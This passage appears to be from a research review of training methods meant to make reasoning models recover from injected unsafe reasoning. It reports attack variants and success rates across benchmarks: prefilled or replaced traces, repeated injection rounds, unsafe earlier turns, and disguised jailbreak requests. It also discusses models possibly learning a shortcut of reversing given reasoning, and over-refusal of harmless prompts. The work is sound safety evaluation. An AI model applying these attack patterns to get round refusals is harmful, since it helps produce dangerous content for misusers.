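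In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating the effect of the trace from that of the model's internal state. They took 100 harmful requests that the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 normally refused, and shifted the model's internal activity towards compliance. The model complied with 39% of the requests when it kept its original trace, and with 94% when it wrote a new trace under the same shift. When they removed the shift but kept the new trace, it complied with 48%. The trace and the internal state therefore each had a substantial effect alone, but the effect was largest when both changed.

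Removing the trace while keeping the shift gave 70% compliance. Yang, Meier and colleagues infer that the original trace had been reinforcing refusal, but they report no test that removed both the trace and the shift, so some of that compliance could come from the missing trace alone. The new traces are also not quite the model's own, because it wrote them in an altered state.

A better experiment would compare passages for one request at a time. Researchers would sample the unaltered model's own traces until they had some openings that leaned towards refusal and some towards compliance, which might take thousands of attempts for a well-trained model. They would match these with another model's openings of the same length, equally explicit about whether to help, then sample perhaps 100 continuations from each.

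If the content of the trace determines whether the model refuses, the model's own unsafe openings and the matched unsafe openings from outside should lead to harmful answers about equally often, and far more often than safe openings do. If outside text has a special influence, the outside unsafe openings should lead to harmful answers more often than the model's own. If the prompt already determines the answer, the model should give nearly the same answers after its own safe and unsafe openings. Running the test on both mixed-outcome prompts and prompts that the model almost always refuses would show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. Recording how often the model writes each kind of opening would give t, and with it an estimate of how much the trace matters in ordinary use.

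## Does learned recovery hold against attacks not seen in training?

RECAP, ARCF and AdvChain each train models on one kind of bad reasoning, and each works well when tested on the same kind. The models may have learned a general skill, checking whether any line of reasoning should continue, or they may have learned only how to respond to one kind of bad text. A general skill should still help when the bad reasoning comes from a new source, appears in a new place or arises from a disguised request. If the models learned only how to respond to one kind of text, the training should help less the more an attack differs from the training data.

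### When the adversary takes more control

RECAP's training gives the model room to change course after a bad opening and encourages it to reconsider. Peng and colleagues designed two harder tests to get around this habit. In the first, the injected reasoning replaces the whole trace, so the model has to answer at once. In the second, the adversary lets the model respond to the bad opening, then imposes the same reasoning again, for up to three rounds. The table gives safety scores on StrongREJECT as percentages.

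| Test | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, bad opening, one round | 79.23 | 98.72 |
| 8B, two rounds | 70.29 | 98.08 |
| 8B, three rounds | 69.65 | 97.44 |
| 8B, whole trace replaced | 70.29 | 98.08 |
| 14B, whole trace replaced | 73.48 | 96.49 |

When the whole reasoning trace was replaced, the smaller student gave harmful answers to 6 of the 313 prompts after RECAP and 93 after DAPO. The larger student gave 11 after RECAP and 83 after DAPO. The students had never trained under this condition, which suggests that they learned a general skill from RECAP.

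Stopping the model from adding to its trace may be less of a departure from training than it looks, though. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, from the group behind ARCF, reports results from the group's own retraining of RECAP. Under injected reasoning, 99.40% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers were safe, but only 57.80% of its traces recognised the harm and turned away from it. The trace and the answer differed in safety in about 29% of outputs. A model that often recovers only in its answer loses little when it can't add to the trace.

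Over the three rounds, the number of harmful answers rose from 4 to 6 to 8 after RECAP training, and from 65 to 93 to 95 after DAPO training. Peng and colleagues say that the decline in safety levels off. It does for DAPO, but the RECAP counts are too small to show a trend. The test also leaves the model's earlier reasoning in place, so a model that recovered in the first round can return to that sound reasoning in the second.

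### When the bad reasoning has another author

RECAP made Qwen3-4B equally robust to injected reasoning whether its practice openings came from a Llama model or from a Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1. The test openings came from a Qwen student both times, so the Llama-trained version was tested on openings from a model family it had not practised on. It also did nearly as well as the Qwen-trained version on disguised requests, scoring 89.88% on WildJailbreak, compared with 90.65% for the Qwen-trained version and 80.72% for DAPO. On FORTRESS, the Llama-trained version, the Qwen-trained version and DAPO scored 84.00%, 84.48% and 74.45% respectively.

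This rules out the narrowest kind of familiarity, in which a model learns to distrust one author's style. The two sources are still similar, since both supply openings that go along with an openly harmful request, in the same part of the trace. A harder test would use careful arguments for helping, written by a person or a much stronger model.

### Disguised requests of new kinds

Peng and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter student on five sets of attacks not used in its training. Three disguise the request as a programming task in different ways. One rewrites it inside a harmless scenario, and one adds text, optimised with access to the model's weights, so that the reasoning starts by going along with the request. The table gives safety scores as percentages. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows the relative reduction in harmful answers with RECAP compared with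 DAPO.

| Type of attack | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task, first version | 29.81 | 63.08 | 84.81 | 59 |
| Programming task, second version | 21.92 | 57.12 | 81.92 | 58 |
| Programming task, third version | 16.15 | 51.92 | 78.85 | 56 |
| Harmless scenario | 27.88 | 61.15 | 84.04 | 59 |
| Optimised text | 30.19 | 70.96 | 88.08 | 59 |

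The same student's reduction was also 58% on WildJailbreak, but it was 94% under injected reasoning. Practice at recovery therefore seems to help against disguised requests in general, and to help much more in the condition the model practised, which would make both explanations partly right. The similar reductions across disguises may be a coincidence, since the 14-billion-parameter student's reduction was 63% on WildJailbreak and 38% on FORTRESS, measured by risk score.

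Between 12% and 21% of these attacks still get a harmful answer after RECAP. An adversary could try all five types once each, and if they worked independently, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the attacks tend to fail on the same requests, but it would still be well above 21% unless the overlap were large.

Two other results suggest that resisting injected text and resisting disguised requests are partly separate skills, and that the second takes more practice. During training, RECAP's score under injection became nearly perfect within the first few hundred updates. On WildJailbreak, which tests disguised requests without injection, DAPO was ahead at first and RECAP overtook it only later. When Peng and colleagues injected bad reasoning into only a quarter of the harmful training prompts, safety improved under injection but not on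 WildJailbreak.

In one published example, the request hid its key words behind unusual characters. The reasoning of both the DAPO-trained model and the RECAP-trained model identified that the request was about a weapon part. The DAPO-trained model's reasoning then continued toward a way to help, while the RECAP-trained model's reasoning turned to whether it should help, and it refused. This is what a general skill would look like, but it is a single example that the researchers picked.

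### Misleading reasoning in a different place

ARCF's results on transfer are less encouraging. ARCF trains models to withstand unsafe reasoning in earlier turns of a conversation, and Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on other attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe answer under their best variant, which uses GRPO, and under GRPO alone. HCoT is the attack described earlier, which misleads a model with reasoning that favours compliance.

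| Test | Llama 8B, GRPO | Llama 8B, + ARCF | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, + ARCF | Qwen 14B, GRPO | Qwen 14B, + ARCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 unsafe earlier turns (trained type) | 86.00 | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.50 | 19.50 | 99.75 |
| Bad opening in the trace | 89.80 | 92.40 | 89.40 | 96.80 | 90.60 | 94.80 |
| FORTRESS | 83.80 | 79.00 | 63.20 | 74.80 | 75.20 | 79.80 |
| HCoT | 32.00 | 26.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 | 26.00 | 38.00 |

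Training with bad earlier turns also raised all three models' scores when the bad reasoning was in the trace itself, which is some evidence that they learned a general recovery skill. GRPO alone had already brought those scores to about 90%, so there was little room for improvement.

Against HCoT, even the best model gave harmful answers 60% of the time. The Qwen3 student's share of safe answers doubled with ARCF, from 20% to 40%, but the Llama student did slightly worse with ARCF than without it. The HCoT scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts. If so, the Llama student gave 16 safe answers with GRPO and 13 with ARCF, a difference that could easily be chance. The Llama student also lost nearly five points on FORTRESS, so there is no sign that ARCF helps it with unfamiliar disguised requests.

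After GRPO alone, the 14-billion-parameter model answered safely 90.60% of the time when its trace began with a bad opening, but only 19.50% of the time after 16 bad earlier turns. Testing only the trace would have made the model seem fairly robust.

Transfer from short conversations to long ones also has limits. The Qwen3 student trained with four bad turns per example scored 97.50% when it was tested with 16 bad turns. A student trained with only two scored 82.25%, below the 88.75% for GRPO training without any bad turns.

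RECAP did better against HCoT when the ARCF group retrained it. The safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student rose from 16% to 50%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter student from 16% to 56%. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 or SafeChain left both models between 14% and 24%. RECAP also held up against 16 harmful examples placed in the prompt. The smaller model's score rose from 95.50% to 100% and the larger model's from 74.75% to 96.60%, so only the larger model improved much.

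These comparisons don't distinguish the effect of recovery practice from that of reinforcement learning in general, because the table of methods has no model trained on the same prompts with plain DAPO. The nearest substitutes are the GRPO models in the ARCF study, which scored 20% and 26% on HCoT. That study used a different judge and training set-up, but a 30-point gap is large enough to suggest that RECAP's bad openings contributed.

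### Could the models have learned to do the opposite?

RECAP and ARCF both pair unsafe reasoning only with harmful requests, and overcautious reasoning only with harmless ones. A model could therefore earn full reward without judging the request, by doing the opposite of what the reasoning it is given favors.

This rule can't explain all of RECAP's safety gains. RECAP also improves safety on disguised requests with no injected text, and half of the safety-related training prompts have no injection, so the model has to judge those on their merits. But the rule could explain part of the near-perfect scores under injection, where familiarity seems to have the strongest effect.

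Researchers could test this by breaking the pairing used in training, starting a harmless request with willing reasoning and a harmful request with reasoning that leans towards refusal. A model that judges the request would still help with the first and refuse the second. A model that has learned to reverse its initial reasoning would refuse the first and, more worryingly, comply with the second. The main tests of both methods keep the pairing from training. Zhou and colleagues did put unsafe turns before harmless requests when they examined the models' internal vectors, and a classifier still recognised those requests as harmless. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how the models would answer.

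### Weaknesses in the tests

AdvChain's test of altered traces is the least independent of its training data. For both the test and the training data, a teacher model inserted a shift towards compliance into a safe trace, but only the training examples went on to a correction. A student model could do well on the test by learning that a correction follows such a shift. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that AdvChain covers only corrections within a single turn, while real attacks may proceed in several steps.

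Disguised requests provide better evidence for AdvChain, since its harmful training prompts are undisguised. Jailbreaks from a separate collection succeeded 9.30% of the time against its 7-billion-parameter student, compared with 28.05% after STAR-1. RealSafe-R1 did about as well, at 8.14%, without any recovery training.

On the altered traces, AdvChain's lead over RealSafe-R1 is small enough to be chance. The standard error of the difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, on n prompts each is

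√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

The two models failed on 14 and 22 of 150 prompts, or 9.3% and 14.7%. The difference is 5.3 points with a standard error of 3.7, which gives a 95% range of roughly −2 to +13 that includes zero. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be more precise, since both were tested on the same requests. RECAP's lead over DAPO under injection, by contrast, is about eight standard errors.

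The refusal counts cast further doubt on AdvChain's lead. A search for refusal phrases found them in 74.00% of AdvChain's answers and 84.67% of RealSafe-R1's. At least 25 of AdvChain's answers, and at least one of RealSafe-R1's, must therefore have contained no refusal phrase and been rated harmless by the judge, Llama-Guard. Those 25 may have been safe and useful, but if Llama-Guard missed harmful content in eight of them, AdvChain's lead would disappear.

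Differences in judging make it hard to compare studies. The same untrained Qwen3 student scored 6% on HCoT in the ARCF paper and 16% in a later paper from the same group. On FORTRESS's harmless prompts, the two papers report that it gave acceptable answers 6.4% and 95.2% of the time, using the same judge model with different instructions. After STAR-1 training, the reported rates are similar, at 88.8% and 93.2%, so one of the untrained figures may be wrong.

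Peng and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the human majority on 250 responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, answers to requests disguised as programming tasks may be harder to judge because the harmful content can be spread through the code.

The whole-trace and repeated attacks are adaptive in the sense that Peng and colleagues designed them with RECAP in mind, but they were then applied as fixed procedures. The whole-trace test also used only the model's most likely answer. A determined adversary would try many openings and keep the ones that worked. If each opening had an independent 1.3% chance of success, the rate in the one-round test, at least one of 50 would succeed about 47% of the time. If the failures all come from a few unusual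 prompts, trying more openings would help the adversary much less. Researchers can't tell from the published averages which case holds, but they could find out by testing many openings on each prompt.

None of the models trained with these methods has more than 14 billion parameters, and most are weakly aligned students of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models might recover better because they are better at judging requests, but they might also recover less well, since the 32-billion-parameter student lost the most safety in the trace-swapping experiment.

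### Tests by other groups and on frontier models

There appears to be no dedicated replication of RECAP, AdvChain or ARCF. The ARCF group came closest by retraining RECAP with different training prompts and a different judge. The 14-billion-parameter student, the only model used in both studies, had a safety score of 99.04% under injected reasoning, close to the 98.08% that Peng and colleagues reported. This result supports the claim that RECAP makes models very robust to bad openings, but the retraining did not repeat the central comparison with DAPO.

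The same retraining partly confirms that RECAP needn't cause over-refusal. The 14-billion-parameter student answered 93.00% of XSTest's safe prompts helpfully, up from 92.67%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 66.45% to 76.00%, but it still refused or hedged on many of these prompts, and its score on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts, stayed at about 67%. SARA, the group's own method, raised its OR-Bench score to 91.21%.

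A second group retrained RECAP for *Self-ReSET*, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The group trained only on undisguised requests, so every jailbreak it tested was of a type not seen in training. It reports that practising on the model's own mistakes gives better recovery than the other methods tested. Both groups were comparing RECAP with a method they were proposing, so they had less reason than RECAP's creators to tune it carefully. This makes RECAP's strong results in the ARCF tests more convincing and any poor results less convincing.

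There is much less evidence about frontier models. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5's susceptibility to prefills, or inserted text, and found "a few minor regressions" in this and in susceptibility to harmful system prompts compared with Sonnet 4.6, although resistance to misuse improved overall. This suggests that resistance to inserted text doesn't automatically improve along with other kinds of safety.

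A prefill test may not test recovery, because the inserted text may be in the visible reply instead of the reasoning, and a model can pass by ignoring the text from the start. There seem to be no published results for RECAP, AdvChain or ARCF on a frontier model. Outside researchers would struggle to produce them, because they can't retrain a closed model and companies such as Anthropic no longer let customers write the start of a model's output. The models' developers could run such tests, ideally with attacks designed by people who had no part in the training.
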